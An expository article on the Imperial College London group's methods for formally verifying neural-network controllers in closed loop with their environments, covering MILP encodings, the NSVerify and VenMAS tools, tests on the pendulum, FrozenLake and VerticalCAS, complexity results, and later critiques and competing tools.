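# Imperial College London's research on verifying neural agents in closed loop with their environment

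## What the group set out to verify, and why

Since 2018, a group at Imperial College London led by computer scientist Alessio Lomuscio has developed methods for proving that a system steered by a trained neural network stays within stated bounds, or for producing a concrete run in which it does not. The work belongs to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check whether a system meets a written requirement. Engineers already apply formal verification to hardware and automatic flight control. Neural networks are harder to verify because their behaviour comes from a large number of numerical weights adjusted during training, rather than from rules someone wrote down.

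The group's first worked example, in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018), is a pendulum task from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of practice tasks for learning programs. Twenty times a second, a network reads the pendulum's angle and angular velocity and computes a torque (a turning force) between −2 and 2, which should bring the pendulum upright and hold it there. Even if the network did well in every trial, that would not prove that it never lets the pendulum fall, whatever the starting position within some allowed range.

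More trials cannot show that the pendulum never falls, because the range contains infinitely many starting positions. Even a million runs, combining a thousand angles with a thousand angular velocities, would leave gaps between the tested positions. The pendulum will usually behave inside a gap much as it does at the edges, but a network's output can change steeply over a short distance, and a small difference in the first push can grow over the following steps, so a gap may contain a failure that the trials miss. According to Akintunde and colleagues, test data can provide statistical guarantees at most. Verification software treats the starting angle as an unknown, like the x in an equation, and searches for any value that leads to a fall. It either returns such a value or proves that none exists, a result that covers every starting position in the range.

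### The loop and its vocabulary

The pendulum and its network form a closed loop: the agent's actions change the environment, and the agent then observes the changed environment. A thermostat does the same when it switches on a heater and then reads the warmer temperature. The group's formal model of such an arrangement is the neural agent-environment system. It consists of an environment with states and a transition rule, an agent whose actions a neural network computes, and a set of starting states. If *s* is the present state, *f* the function that the network computes and *t* the transition rule, the next state is

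*s′ = t(s, f(s))*

and applying the rule again and again gives a run. In a toy case from the 2018 paper the agent applies a constant torque of 0.5 whatever happens. The pendulum starts exactly vertical with an angular velocity of 0.1. Three steps later its angle is 0.0264 radians and its angular velocity 0.3391, so it is on its way down. A competent agent would have pushed back.

The networks in this work consist of layers of units. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies the ReLU function, max(0, x), which turns negative values into 0 and leaves others unchanged. A feed-forward network's output depends only on its current input, so the same angle and velocity always produce the same torque. A recurrent network also keeps an internal state, which makes its output depend on the whole sequence of inputs so far. A recurrent controller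 that receives only the pendulum's angle could still respond to its speed by comparing successive angles.

Reachability is the question of whether any run from the allowed starting states reaches a given set of states, usually unsafe ones. An example is whether a pendulum that starts within 5 degrees of vertical can ever lean by more than 30. A bounded property covers a fixed number of time steps. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a cart on a track 100 units long, which must be no more than 10 units from the start after five steps. The bound makes a large practical difference because a solver can work through five steps written out in full, but it can't do the same for a property with no last step.

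A sound verification method never declares a property true when the model violates it, so it will not pass a controller that can drop the pendulum in the model. A complete method, given enough time, always settles whether the property holds in the model. Completeness rules out a program that returned "cannot tell" for every controller, which would be sound but useless. Both definitions concern only the model, meaning the pendulum's equations and the network's weights, so they do not cover a real pendulum with a worn bearing. When a property fails, the group's tools return a counterexample trace, which lists each state and action in a run that violates it.

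### One decision, or a sequence of them

The group's first paper on neural networks, *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017), studied a single network in open loop, where no output returns as a later input. Lomuscio and Maganti wanted to determine what the network can output for a given set of inputs. They rewrote the network and the question as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints over real and whole-number variables, which a solver either satisfies or proves unsatisfiable. They proved that the program has a solution exactly when some allowed input produces the output in question.

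Lomuscio and Maganti's main test was a cart that slides along a track with a pole hinged on top. The controller had four inputs (the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and angular velocity), three hidden layers of 16 units, and two outputs. One output scored a 10-newton push to the right and the other a 10-newton push to the left, with higher scores meaning higher predicted reward. They asked four questions about the controller.

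The group first checked whether the network scores a push to the right at least 100 higher than a push to the left when the cart is still and centred and the pole leans 5 degrees to the right. Running the network would have answered this, since it concerns a single state. They then checked the same property over a range of states that no number of runs could cover, with positions within 0.5 of the centre, speeds up to 0.2 either way, angles of 4 to 5 degrees and angular velocities up to 0.1. In the third check, the cart was within 0.4 of the left end of the track, the pole leaned between 1.5 and 2 degrees to the right, and the push to the right had to score only 10 higher. The solver found no violation in any of the three cases.

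The fourth question widened the range of speeds and angles, and this time the solver returned a state. The cart is at −2.0 on a track that ends at −2.4, it is moving left at 0.4, and the pole leans very slightly to the right. The cart's position, its motion and the pole's lean all call for a push to the right, but Lomuscio and Maganti report that the controller pushes left. Strictly, the solver's result shows only that the controller did not favour a push to the right by the required margin, but anyone can check the direction by running the network on that state. They called this a bug in the controller and stressed that the search took less than a second, while testing might take considerably longer to find the fault.

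Computers store rounded numbers, so even on a single network the verification could be unsound: a solver might report "no solution" only because rounding had excluded a real one. Lomuscio and Maganti therefore allowed a little slack between one layer and the next, and capped the total at one millionth, or one ten-thousandth for networks with yes-or-no inputs. The cart questions took hundredths of a second to solve, while the hardest question about the acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing itself up, took 47 seconds on a network with hidden layers of 64 and 168 units. They attributed such differences mainly to the size of the state space to search and the number of variables, especially those that can only be 0 or 1.

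The 2017 method could not establish whether the cart ever runs off the track. One wrong push may do no harm if the next few correct it. A controller whose individual pushes all look sensible may still carry the cart over the end after fifty steps, because each push changes the state from which the network computes the next one. The analyst chooses the whole set of inputs in an open-loop question, but only the initial set in a closed loop, where the network's earlier outputs and the laws of motion determine every later input.

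### Where the work came from

Lomuscio worked in logic before turning to neural networks. In *Towards Verifiable AI*, Lomuscio describes a 1999 doctorate in formal epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, and work on model checking multi-agent systems in the 2000s. Model checking uses software to determine whether a logical formula holds in a mathematical model of a system. Multi-agent systems are programs or robots that act side by side, and the formulas can express what the agents know, what they can bring about and what happens over time. Kouvaros, a member of the group, reports in the overview *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* that for some robot swarms the group could compute a cutoff, a number of robots such that checking swarms up to that size determines whether the formula holds for swarms of any size. The EU-Japan Centre's technology-transfer listing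 *autonomous system safety model checker toolkit* mentions a proof of concept on autonomous submarines.

All of these methods required agents written in a programming language. A trained network has no program of this kind to check, and the group expected such networks to handle more and more of what robots and vehicles do.

Lalit Maganti made the first attempt at the new problem in a six-month master's project under Lomuscio. The project report, *Verification of feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, covers the single-network method and a first version of the loop, called a "network system". Maganti first planned to merge agent and environment into one network, then tried a separate network for each but found the result too complicated to understand. The final version kept a network for the agent and described the environment by a combination of ordinary non-linear functions. Maganti wanted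 to check properties that unfold over time, but worked out the approximation fully only for systems with two state variables, and reported limited confidence in its correctness because no other technique existed to compare it with. After advice from the project's second marker, Maganti left recurrent networks out of the report.

Other groups worked on verifying single networks before and during Imperial's work. In 2010 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella verified networks of about 20 units with a smoother activation function than ReLU. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which extends a classic algorithm for linear programs to handle ReLU units, and Rüdiger Ehlers published Planet, which combines linear programming with a logic solver. Akintunde and colleagues write in the 2018 paper that these two tools and their own appear to have been developed in parallel, with no contact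 between the research groups. All the other tools they reviewed checked only what a network can output, and they saw a gap in verifying a network in a loop with its environment.

### The people and the funding

Michael Akintunde, who began a doctorate under Lomuscio in 2017, is the first author of the four conference papers that developed the closed-loop method, and Lomuscio is a co-author of all four. Maganti and Edoardo Pirovano also co-wrote the 2018 paper on memoryless agents. Pirovano and Andreea Kevorchian were co-authors of the 2019 paper, in which the group turned to recurrent networks. Elena Botoeva and Panagiotis Kouvaros co-wrote both 2020 papers. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) deals with environments in which one action can have several outcomes, and the other 2020 paper deals with several agents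 at once. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) took up properties without a time limit. NSVerify, its recurrent extension RNSVerify, and two versions of a later tool, VenMAS, accompanied the 2018 to 2020 papers and are still available under open-source licences, according to SAIL's *Software*.

Much of the funding came from the United States. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research arm, part-funded the 2018 paper through its Assured Autonomy programme, and Kouvaros acknowledges support from the same programme. The Royal Academy of Engineering supported Lomuscio with a Chair in Emerging Technologies. Akintunde held a doctoral scholarship from a centre funded by the British research council EPSRC.

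The group began as the Verification of Autonomous Systems group and had become the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL) by October 2019, according to SAIL's *Three new PhD students join the group!* (2019). Lomuscio still leads it in 2026, and its interests have widened. SAIL now lists conversational assistants and agents that run business workflows among its applications, and Lomuscio describes the theme since 2025 as multimodal and agentic AI, including robots. Several of the authors have left. Akintunde defended the dissertation in April 2021 and moved to King's College London. The team page of NeVerTools' *Neural Verification* lists Botoeva as a lecturer at the University of Kent. Mehran Hosseini was a postdoctoral researcher in Nicola Paoletti's group at King's until 2025 and then became a lecturer at Manchester, according to Paoletti's DDV Lab.

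### The claims as the group first made them

Akintunde and colleagues argued in 2018 that learned components would become key parts of robots and autonomous vehicles, and that these would be closed-loop systems. They were "not aware of any method that can give guarantees" on how such systems behave, and offered theirs as a first contribution. They started with reachability because it often takes less computation to check than richer statements about time and, in their view, is often the only property that one can realistically verify on a real system. They claimed that their procedure is sound and complete for a fixed number of steps and for environments that linear constraints can describe exactly.

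The 2019 paper states the safety claim more directly, saying that the analysis can show that a system "does not enter an unsafe region of the state space" in any possible execution. Akintunde and colleagues tie this to certification, the formal approval of a machine for use. Autonomous systems are hard to certify because their behaviour is hard to predict, and the existing verification methods did not apply to parts produced by machine learning. They wrote that methods for such parts were urgently required. They knew of no earlier formal verification of systems with recurrent networks either, and they again called their procedure sound and complete, this time for runs of bounded length.

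## Memoryless agents: turning the loop into linear constraints

The group's 2018 method rewrites a question about the closed loop as a MILP, as Lomuscio and Maganti had done for a single network. It covers memoryless agents, which choose each action using only the current state of the environment. Akintunde and colleagues also assume that the agent observes the whole state and that training has finished, so the weights are constants. This makes the weighted sums inside the network linear, but the ReLU function is still nonlinear because its graph has a corner at zero.

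### Encoding one unit

Let *z* be the weighted sum that enters a unit and *y* the unit's output. The encoding adds a switch *δ*, which can only be 0 or 1, and a constant *M* larger than any size *z* can reach. Four constraints then describe the unit:

*y ≥ z*

*y ≤ z + Mδ*

*y ≥ 0*

*y ≤ M(1 − δ)*

When *M* = 10 and the input *z* is −2, *δ* cannot be 0, because the first two constraints would force *y* to be −2, which the third forbids. So *δ* must be 1. The last two constraints then force the output *y* to be 0, which the first two allow, since they only require *y* to be between −2 and 8. When the input is 3, *δ* cannot be 1, because *y* would have to be at least 3 and at most 0. So *δ* must be 0, and the output is 3. Both outputs equal max(0, *z*).

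*M* can be too small or too large. With *M* = 2, an input of 3 has no solution under either setting of the switch, so the solver could miss a real failing run and wrongly report a proof. A very large *M* avoids this error but slows the solver. Solvers first let the switches take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve, and use the answer to discard whole groups of settings. For an input of −2 and *M* = 10, a switch at 0.6 allows outputs up to 4. With *M* = 1,000, the fractional version allows outputs up to 499, so its answer is almost useless for discarding settings.

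The 2018 paper fixes a large enough constant. Later tools, such as the one in *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025), compute separate limits for each unit. If a unit's input always lies between −3 and 4, its constraints cap the fractional output at about 0.57, whereas *M* = 10 allowed 4. A unit whose input never changes sign doesn't need a switch, so good limits also make some switches unnecessary. On one of the paper's benchmarks, better limits cut the number of switches from 126 to 53 and the running time by 13%.

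### Chaining the steps

The environment's transition rule must also be linearly definable, meaning that finitely many linear constraints with real and whole-number variables express it exactly. Akintunde and colleagues give the example of a 1 kg cart on a frictionless track of length 10. Once a second, the agent chooses a force *a* between −1 and 1 newton. The position *p* becomes *p + u + a/2* and the velocity *u* becomes *u + a*, unless the cart would leave the track, in which case it stops at the end. Switches can express the choice between moving normally and stopping.

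For a run of *n* steps, the method makes *n* copies of the network's constraints and *n* copies of the environment's, each with its own variables. It sets the output of each copy equal to the input of the next. It also constrains the first state to be in the starting set and the last to be in the target set, usually the unsafe states.

Suppose the cart starts at rest at position 0, and the target is a position of 3 or more after two steps. Two full pushes bring the cart only to 2, so no values satisfy all the constraints, whatever network computes the forces. This infeasibility proves that no run reaches the target. If the target is a position of 1.5 or more and the network pushes hard enough, the program is feasible. The solver then returns a value for every variable, including each state and force, and these values form the counterexample trace.

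This program describes the state after exactly *n* steps. To show that nothing goes wrong within eight steps, an analyst has to check it for each *n* from 1 to 8.

### Four questions and their cost

Akintunde and colleagues define four problems:

- whether the system can reach the target in one step
- whether it can do so in a given number *n* of steps
- whether it can do so in any number of steps
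- whether the agent can take a given action, such as full torque to the left, after *n* steps.

They prove that the three fixed-length problems are NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and it is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size.

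To show that the problem is in NP, the proof uses a starting state as the candidate solution, which a computer can check by running the system forward and seeing where it ends up. To show that the problem is NP-hard, it uses a construction from the Reluplex paper that encodes 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, in a ReLU network. The environment in this part only copies the agent's action into its state.

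The argument for membership in NP has a gap, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) found in the Reluplex version, in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. The argument proposes a starting state, which is a list of real numbers, but doesn't show that these numbers are short enough to write down and check quickly. The result still holds, and one way to repair the proof is to propose the switch settings instead. Once every switch has a value, the problem becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. According to *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

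Without a step limit, the procedure collects the states reachable in one step, then in up to two, and so on, until a further step adds nothing new. If that happens after *k* steps, checking the first *k* steps answers the question for any number of steps. But the collection may keep growing forever. For example, if an environment starts at 1 and halves its state at every step, each step adds a new number (1/2, 1/4, 1/8), so the procedure never confirms that the state never reaches 0. For environments in which one action can have several outcomes, Akintunde and colleagues proved in 2020 that no algorithm can answer every question of this kind.

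### The pendulum tests

NSVerify, the tool that implements the method for the fixed-length problems, builds the program and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial solver. Akintunde and colleagues tested it on the Gym pendulum. With their constants filled in, the equations for one step of a twentieth of a second are:

*new velocity = velocity + 0.75 × sin(angle) + 0.15 × torque*

*new angle = angle + 0.05 × new velocity*

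(Their figures for the toy case with constant torque, 0.0264 and 0.3391 after three steps, come from a slightly different rule that moves the angle by the old velocity. The equations as printed give 0.0390 and 0.3477.)

The pendulum's dynamics involve the sine function, which is not linearly definable. Akintunde and colleagues therefore trained ReLU networks to approximate sine and cosine, and combined them into a piecewise-linear surrogate environment that replaces the non-linear dynamics during verification. All of NSVerify's pendulum results concern this surrogate.

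The first test starts with the pendulum leaning left, at an angle between −π/8 and −π/16 (about −0.39 to −0.20 radians), and moving further left at a velocity between −0.18 and −0.10. It checks whether the velocity can reach −0.20 or beyond after one step. NSVerify found that it can. From an angle of −0.049 and a velocity of −0.165, the agent applies a tiny torque of −0.018 in the wrong direction, and the velocity becomes −0.200. The mirror-image test on the right returned "infeasible", so the agent met the requirement there. The requirement was demanding, since at the far corner of the range the agent must use at least 1.78 of its 2 units of torque to meet it. Akintunde and colleagues concluded that the controller behaves asymmetrically, and suggested bias in the training data or an unwanted feature of the training algorithm as possible causes.

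The trace starts at −0.049, well outside the printed range of starting angles. That value is −π/64 to three decimals, so the test may have used a different range from the one in the paper. If only the left-hand test used a different range, the two tests were not mirror images and the evidence for asymmetry is weaker. The trace still shows a state in which the agent pushes the wrong way.

Each one-step program had 1,214 constraints and 975 variables, 246 of them binary, and took Gurobi about 50 milliseconds. In principle the binary variables allow about 10⁷⁴ combinations, so the solver must rule out nearly all of them without trying each one.

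In the longer tests, the pendulum starts between vertical and π/64 to the right, with a velocity between 0 and 0.3, also to the right. The tests check whether its angle can still exceed a small threshold after *n* steps. With enough steps the program became infeasible, meaning that the agent always brings the pendulum below the threshold. Smaller thresholds needed more steps. The programs grew in proportion to *n*, but the solving time grew much faster. It was 0.06 seconds for one step and, depending on the threshold, 1.5 to 2.2 seconds for four and 77 to 150 seconds for eight, which cover only 0.4 seconds of the pendulum's motion.

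### Speed on single networks

Akintunde and colleagues had no other closed-loop tool to test against, so they compared NSVerify with other tools on single networks. The TwinStream benchmark has 81 properties, each with its own network of two identical streams that receive the same input. The last layer subtracts one stream's output from the other's and adds a positive constant, so the network always outputs that constant. The tools had two hours per property to prove that the output is positive.

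| Tool | Share solved | Average time | Times fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIP | 69.14% | 2,430 s | 7 |
| Planet | 64.20% | 2,808 s | 29 |
| NSVerify | 62.96% | 2,107 s | 16 |
| Reluplex | 53.08% | 2,136 s | 4 |
| BaB | 29.63% | 5,213 s | 5 |

NSVerify had the lowest average time but solved five fewer properties than MIP. MIP is another group's reimplementation of the MILP approach from Lomuscio and Maganti's 2017 paper and a similar one by Cheng and colleagues. So the encoding was competitive in 2018, at least for proving true properties. TwinStream contains no false properties, so it doesn't measure how fast a tool finds counterexamples.

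The ranking is long out of date. Developers now compare such tools in a yearly competition, which had eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Branch-and-bound, the approach behind BaB, splits a hard problem into smaller ones and bounds each. It came last on TwinStream, but combined with fast bounding on graphics processors, it is now the basis of the leading tools for single networks.

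### The surrogate environment

The main weakness of the pendulum results is the surrogate, whose error can be seen from the printed traces alone. For the one-step trace, the true equations give a velocity of about −0.204, but NSVerify reports −0.200. Rounding in the printed figures can explain at most about 0.0015 of this gap. Everything in the equation except the sine is linear, so the rest must come from the surrogate's approximation of the sine, which is too high by about 0.006.

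A two-step trace in the paper has the same fault. It starts at an angle of 0.049 and a velocity of 0.115, and the agent applies torques of −1.54 and −0.93. NSVerify reports velocities of −0.075 and then −0.176. The true equations with the same torques give −0.079 and −0.185, so the gap roughly doubles from the first step to the second.

Both counterexamples still hold after the correction. The true velocity in the one-step trace is even further past the limit, and the true angle in the two-step trace ends at 0.036, still above the threshold of π/100 (0.031). Anyone can check a counterexample by replaying it in the true equations with the actual network.

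A proof cannot be checked this way. If the agent had applied no torque in the one-step trace, the surrogate's velocity would be about −0.197, which is within the limit, but the true velocity would be about −0.202, which is outside it. If the surrogate also stayed within the limit from every other starting state, NSVerify would report "infeasible" for a controller that breaks the limit.

Akintunde and colleagues allow several ways of measuring the surrogate's error, such as the average difference over a representative sample. An average can be small even when the error is large in a few places. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, trained a network to predict 50 steps of a simple non-linear system. Its mean squared error on test data was only 0.002, yet their method found 29 cases in which the prediction was off by more than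 the tolerance of 0.1. On the pendulum even a small error matters, because the controller works near the vertical, where the sine is small. At an angle of 0.049, for example, an error of 0.006 is 12% of the sine.

In their 2018 paper, Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation matters more as the number of steps grows, but say it can be made arbitrarily precise. They rely on the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that some network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. But the theorem doesn't show that a particular trained network is that close. A more precise surrogate would also usually need more units, and so more switches, in every step. The claim of soundness and completeness holds for the cart on its track, where the constraints are exact, but for the pendulum it holds only for the surrogate.

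Mathiesen and colleagues compute the missing worst-case bound by dividing the state space into boxes. In each box, they replace the true dynamics with a linear formula plus a proven limit on its error, and a network verifier checks that the surrogate stays close enough. Where the check fails only because the linear formula is too crude, they split the box and try again. They certified surrogates with three layers of 64 units for ten systems, each in under 95 seconds, while an older method ran for more than an hour on eight of them.

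The model can then treat the error as a bounded disturbance. If the pendulum's imitation sine were never off by more than 0.01, adding an unknown amount between −0.0075 and 0.0075 to the velocity at every step would make the model include every true run. These constraints are also linear, so NSVerify's encoding could include them. An "infeasible" result would then again be a proof about the true equations, apart from rounding in the solver.

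### Enclosing the true dynamics

Other researchers did without the trained surrogate. In *OVERT*, Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) cite the 2018 paper among methods that approximate the dynamics from data, and object that a proof about such an approximation does not support sound claims about the original system. Their tool breaks the equations into simple functions and encloses each non-linear one between two piecewise-linear curves, one above it and one below. Where the sine curves upwards, for instance, straight lines between points on the curve lie above it and tangents lie below. The constraints allow any value between the two bounds, so they include every possible run of the system and some impossible ones.

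This reverses the kind of error, so an "infeasible" result now holds for the true equations, but a "feasible" one may be a false alarm. Tighter curves reduce false alarms but add switches. However, Sidrane and colleagues found that switches from the dynamics slowed the solver much less than switches from the network.

They proved that a pendulum starting between 1 and 1.2 radians never swings past about −0.22 radians within 25 steps of 0.1 seconds each. The proof took 77 seconds when the solver searched directly for a violation, and 99 seconds when they computed the reachable states first. Another tool took 483 seconds, and its estimate of the reachable states was too loose to prove the bound. Their pendulum has much weaker gravity and a different controller from NSVerify's, so the times are not comparable with NSVerify's.

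Looseness tends to build up over time. Drawing a box around the states reachable after one step and starting the next step from that box takes relatively little computation, but the box includes states that the system can't reach, and each new box adds more. Chaining all the steps in one program, as the 2018 encoding does, avoids this buildup but takes much more computation. OVERT combines the two methods. It uses boxes for most steps, and for the pendulum it solved chained programs only at steps 10, 20 and 25.

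Newer tools are much faster. OvertPoly, which Akinwande and colleagues presented in 2025, encloses functions of several variables at once. It verified a cruise-control system in 12 seconds, compared with 111 seconds for OVERT's verifier, and a steered vehicle in a little over an hour, compared with four and a half hours. However, its estimate of the reachable states was somewhat looser.

Its successor CLIPPER, presented in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), replaces the MILP with bound propagation. This fast method carries lower and upper limits through the network, but may overestimate the range of the network's outputs. CLIPPER also applies it to the dynamics, and splits the problem wherever the limits are too loose. It verified the cruise control in half a second and the vehicle in 79 seconds. For a pendulum followed over 20 steps, it computed the reachable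 states in 0.2 seconds, although the benchmark's safety requirement turned out to be false.

CLIPPER handled 10 of the 12 problems in a 2025 competition for closed-loop verifiers, but failed on a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. It describes the reachable states as boxes, which fit badly when the set rotates. All three tools also enclose equations that advance in fixed time steps, so their proofs don't cover a machine's motion between steps.

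## Uncertain environments and several agents

In the 2018 model, taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. This is too simple for an aircraft, because a pilot told to climb may do so gently or sharply. In 2020 Akintunde and colleagues extended the model to non-deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state can lead to several next states. The extended model does not assign probabilities to these states.

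In an uncertain environment, a single starting state can lead to many runs. With three possible outcomes per step, there are three runs after one step, nine after two and 59,049 after ten. "The system reaches the goal" could mean that it does so on every run or on at least one, so anyone writing a property has to specify which.

### Slippery ice

FrozenLake, another practice task from OpenAI Gym, shows the difference. In the group's version, an agent crosses a three-by-three grid of tiles, numbered row by row. It starts on tile 1 and should reach tile 9 without falling into the holes at tiles 3 and 7. The ice may carry it in the direction it chose or at a right angle to either side, so an agent that heads down from tile 5 can end up on tile 8, 4 or 6.

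The group writes properties in bounded CTL, a version of computation tree logic, which is a standard logic for branching time. Its basic statements are linear inequalities about the state, which "and" and "or" can combine. Two operators add time:

- *AXᵏ φ* means that φ holds after *k* steps on all paths.
- *EXᵏ φ* means that φ holds after *k* steps on some path.

The state in FrozenLake is a list of nine numbers, with a 1 for the agent's tile and 0 for the others. The agent is not in a hole if the third and seventh numbers are below 0.1, and it is at the goal if the ninth is above 0.9. The "safe" property requires the agent to avoid the holes for the first *k* steps on all paths. "Safe and successful" requires it to avoid them for *k* − 1 steps and to be on the goal tile at step *k*, again on all paths.

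For the 2021 journal version of the paper, Akintunde and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 units and checked both properties for up to ten steps. The agent always avoided the holes, but it was not guaranteed to reach the goal in a given number of steps.

The failure is weak evidence about the network, because no controller could have passed. In Gym's version of the game, an agent that moves against the edge of the grid stays where it is. Whichever direction the agent chooses on tile 1, it may slide into the top or left edge, so there is always a path on which it never leaves that tile. If the three outcomes were equally likely, an agent that always tries to move down from tile 1 would still be there after ten steps about once in 59,049 attempts. Bounded CTL doesn't take probabilities into account, so this one path violates the property.

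Safety depends on the controller. An agent that heads down from tile 2 may slide into the hole at tile 3. If it heads left instead, it can only end up on tile 1, 2 or 5.

### One program or many

To check that all paths are safe, the method again looks for an unsafe one. Akintunde and colleagues allow only strict inequalities in properties because negating "less than" gives "at least", which MILP solvers can handle.

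They offer two procedures. The monolithic one builds a single MILP, with switches that let the solver choose an outcome at each step. For a safety property over *k* steps with *b* outcomes per step, the program's size grows in proportion to *k × b* times the size of the system's description. A property that only has to hold on some path needs a larger program. It fails only if every path fails, so the program needs a copy of every branch and its size grows with *k × bᵏ*.

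The compositional procedure fixes the outcomes beforehand and writes a separate program for each sequence of outcomes. Checking a safety property then requires *bᵏ* programs, which several processors can solve in parallel. One feasible program refutes the property, but a proof requires all of them to be infeasible.

Fixing the outcomes also gives tighter limits on the variables. In FrozenLake, each separate program starts from a known tile with known slips, so the agent's next tile is known exactly. The single program must cover all three outcomes. After a move down from tile 5, the variables for tiles 4, 6 and 8 can each take any value between 0 and 1, and the limits get looser as they pass through the network at every later step. The compositional procedure proved safety without sending any program to the solver, because the limits alone ruled out every violation. The monolithic procedure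 was much slower from six steps on.

Bounded safety is coNP-complete, so it is about as hard as in the 2018 model. A proposed violation only has to list the outcomes as well as the starting state. Bounded CTL as a whole is harder because its formulas can alternate between "all paths" and "some path", as a chess player does when looking for a move that works against every reply. Akintunde and colleagues proved that verification is then PSpace-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory. Their upper bound is coNExpTime, so a computer could confirm a proposed violation in exponential time. The exact difficulty between these two bounds remains open.

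### Why the number of steps has a limit

The group proved that no algorithm can settle every reachability question that has no step limit. They did this by building an environment that imitates a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Alan Turing had proved that no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever halts. The group's proof does not need branching, so it also applies to the 2018 model.

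The construction stores the tape in the digits of two real numbers, one for each side of the machine's reading head, with the nearest symbol first. Suppose the left number is 0.21, the symbol under the head is 1 and the right number is 0.102. If the machine writes a 2 and moves right, the left number becomes (2 + 0.21)/10 = 0.221. Multiplying the right number by 10 gives 1.02. The whole part, 1, is the new symbol under the head, and the remaining 0.02 is the new right number.

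All of this is linear except rounding down, which jumps at 1 and 2, while the output of a ReLU network never jumps. The proof therefore uses only the digits 0, 1 and 2. The number to round down is then always between 0 and 0.3, 1 and 1.3, or 2 and 2.3, and a small network can round it down because its output can rise from one whole number to the next in the gaps between these ranges. The target set contains the states in which the machine has halted, so an algorithm that could decide every reachability question would also solve the halting problem. The agent in this construction contributes nothing to the computation, but Akintunde and colleagues note that the agent can do the computation instead, with an environment that only copies its action.

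The proof relies on unlimited time and on numbers with unlimited digits. An ordinary 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits, so the tape would soon run out on a real computer. A digital controller and a digital environment together have finitely many states, so a program could in principle check them all, but there are far too many to check in practice.

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) gives a later proof that needs no fractions. In it, a neural network imitates a machine that has only two whole-number counters and a list of instructions such as "add one" or "jump if zero". The network has three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and the environment only returns the network's output to it. The counters can grow without limit, so this proof requires numbers of unlimited size instead of unlimited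 precision. A single hidden layer is enough if the number of inputs and outputs can vary.

Schilling and Zimmermann also show that violations can still be detected in a broad class of environments, including those that switch between several linear rules. Checking one step after another will eventually find a violation if there is one, but may never end if the system is safe.

### Two aircraft

The group's main test was VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot once a second. It has nine possible advisories, such as "do not descend" or "climb at 1500 or more", and nine neural networks, one for each previous advisory. Each network has five hidden layers of 20 units. The network for the previous advisory takes as inputs the altitude difference to the other aircraft, the pilot's climb rate and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. The system then issues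 the advisory that the network scores highest. The environment includes the pilot, who may respond to an instruction to climb with an acceleration of g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is 32.2 ft/s².

The other aircraft flies level, between 129 and 133 feet below, and the pilot is descending towards it with 25 seconds to go. The property requires a vertical separation of more than 100 feet after *k* seconds. VenMAS, the tool that implements both procedures, found a violation for a descent of 22.5 ft/s and *k* = 3. VerticalCAS advises a climb every second, and the pilot accelerates upwards at g/4, or 8.05 ft/s². Each second, the separation changes by the climb rate plus half the acceleration:

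| Time | Climb rate | Vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −22.50 ft/s | 129.000 ft |
| 1 s | −14.45 ft/s | 110.525 ft |
| 2 s | −6.40 ft/s | 100.100 ft |
| 3 s | 1.65 ft/s | 97.725 ft |

The violation depends on how the pilot responds. With the same advice and an acceleration of g/3, the separation after three seconds would be 109.8 feet, which is outside the 100-foot limit. The violation is also mild, because a near mid-air collision also requires less than 500 feet of horizontal separation, and the aircraft are still 22 seconds from that point. If the pilot keeps accelerating at g/4, the vertical separation is back to 103.4 feet one second later. From a descent of 19.5 ft/s the aircraft passed every check, while from 28.5 ft/s it could be inside the limit at four consecutive checks.

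The introduction to both versions of the paper says that solving the separate programs in parallel has "considerable advantages", and cites this aircraft test. The results in the 2020 version support the claim. For a descent of 19.5 ft/s and *k* = 6, eight parallel processes finished the proof in 797 seconds and a single process in 2,174 seconds, while the monolithic program was still unsolved after two hours. The separate programs had up to 21,198 constraints, nearly as many as the monolithic program's 22,116, but each left the solver fewer choices.

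The 2021 version reverses this result. Akintunde and colleagues had tightened the bounds on the variables and left out the networks for advisories that could not have been the previous one, and the monolithic program was now usually the fastest for both proofs and counterexamples. In the hardest cases, running the separate programs in parallel still took about half as long as running them one after another, but it beat the monolithic program in only a few, such as a descent of 39 ft/s with *k* = 9. The introduction still makes the same claim, although in this test it now holds mainly against the sequential version.

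### How complete is "complete"?

Akintunde and colleagues stress that their framework is sound and complete, meaning it produces no false positives or false negatives. This applies to a model that simplifies the pilot. In the original system, the pilot can choose any acceleration between g/4 and g/3. The group reduced this range to three values to keep the number of outcomes finite. These include the two extremes, which would be enough if the advice never changed. But an acceleration between two of the values could lead to a state where the network gives different advice, and the check would miss any violation that followed.

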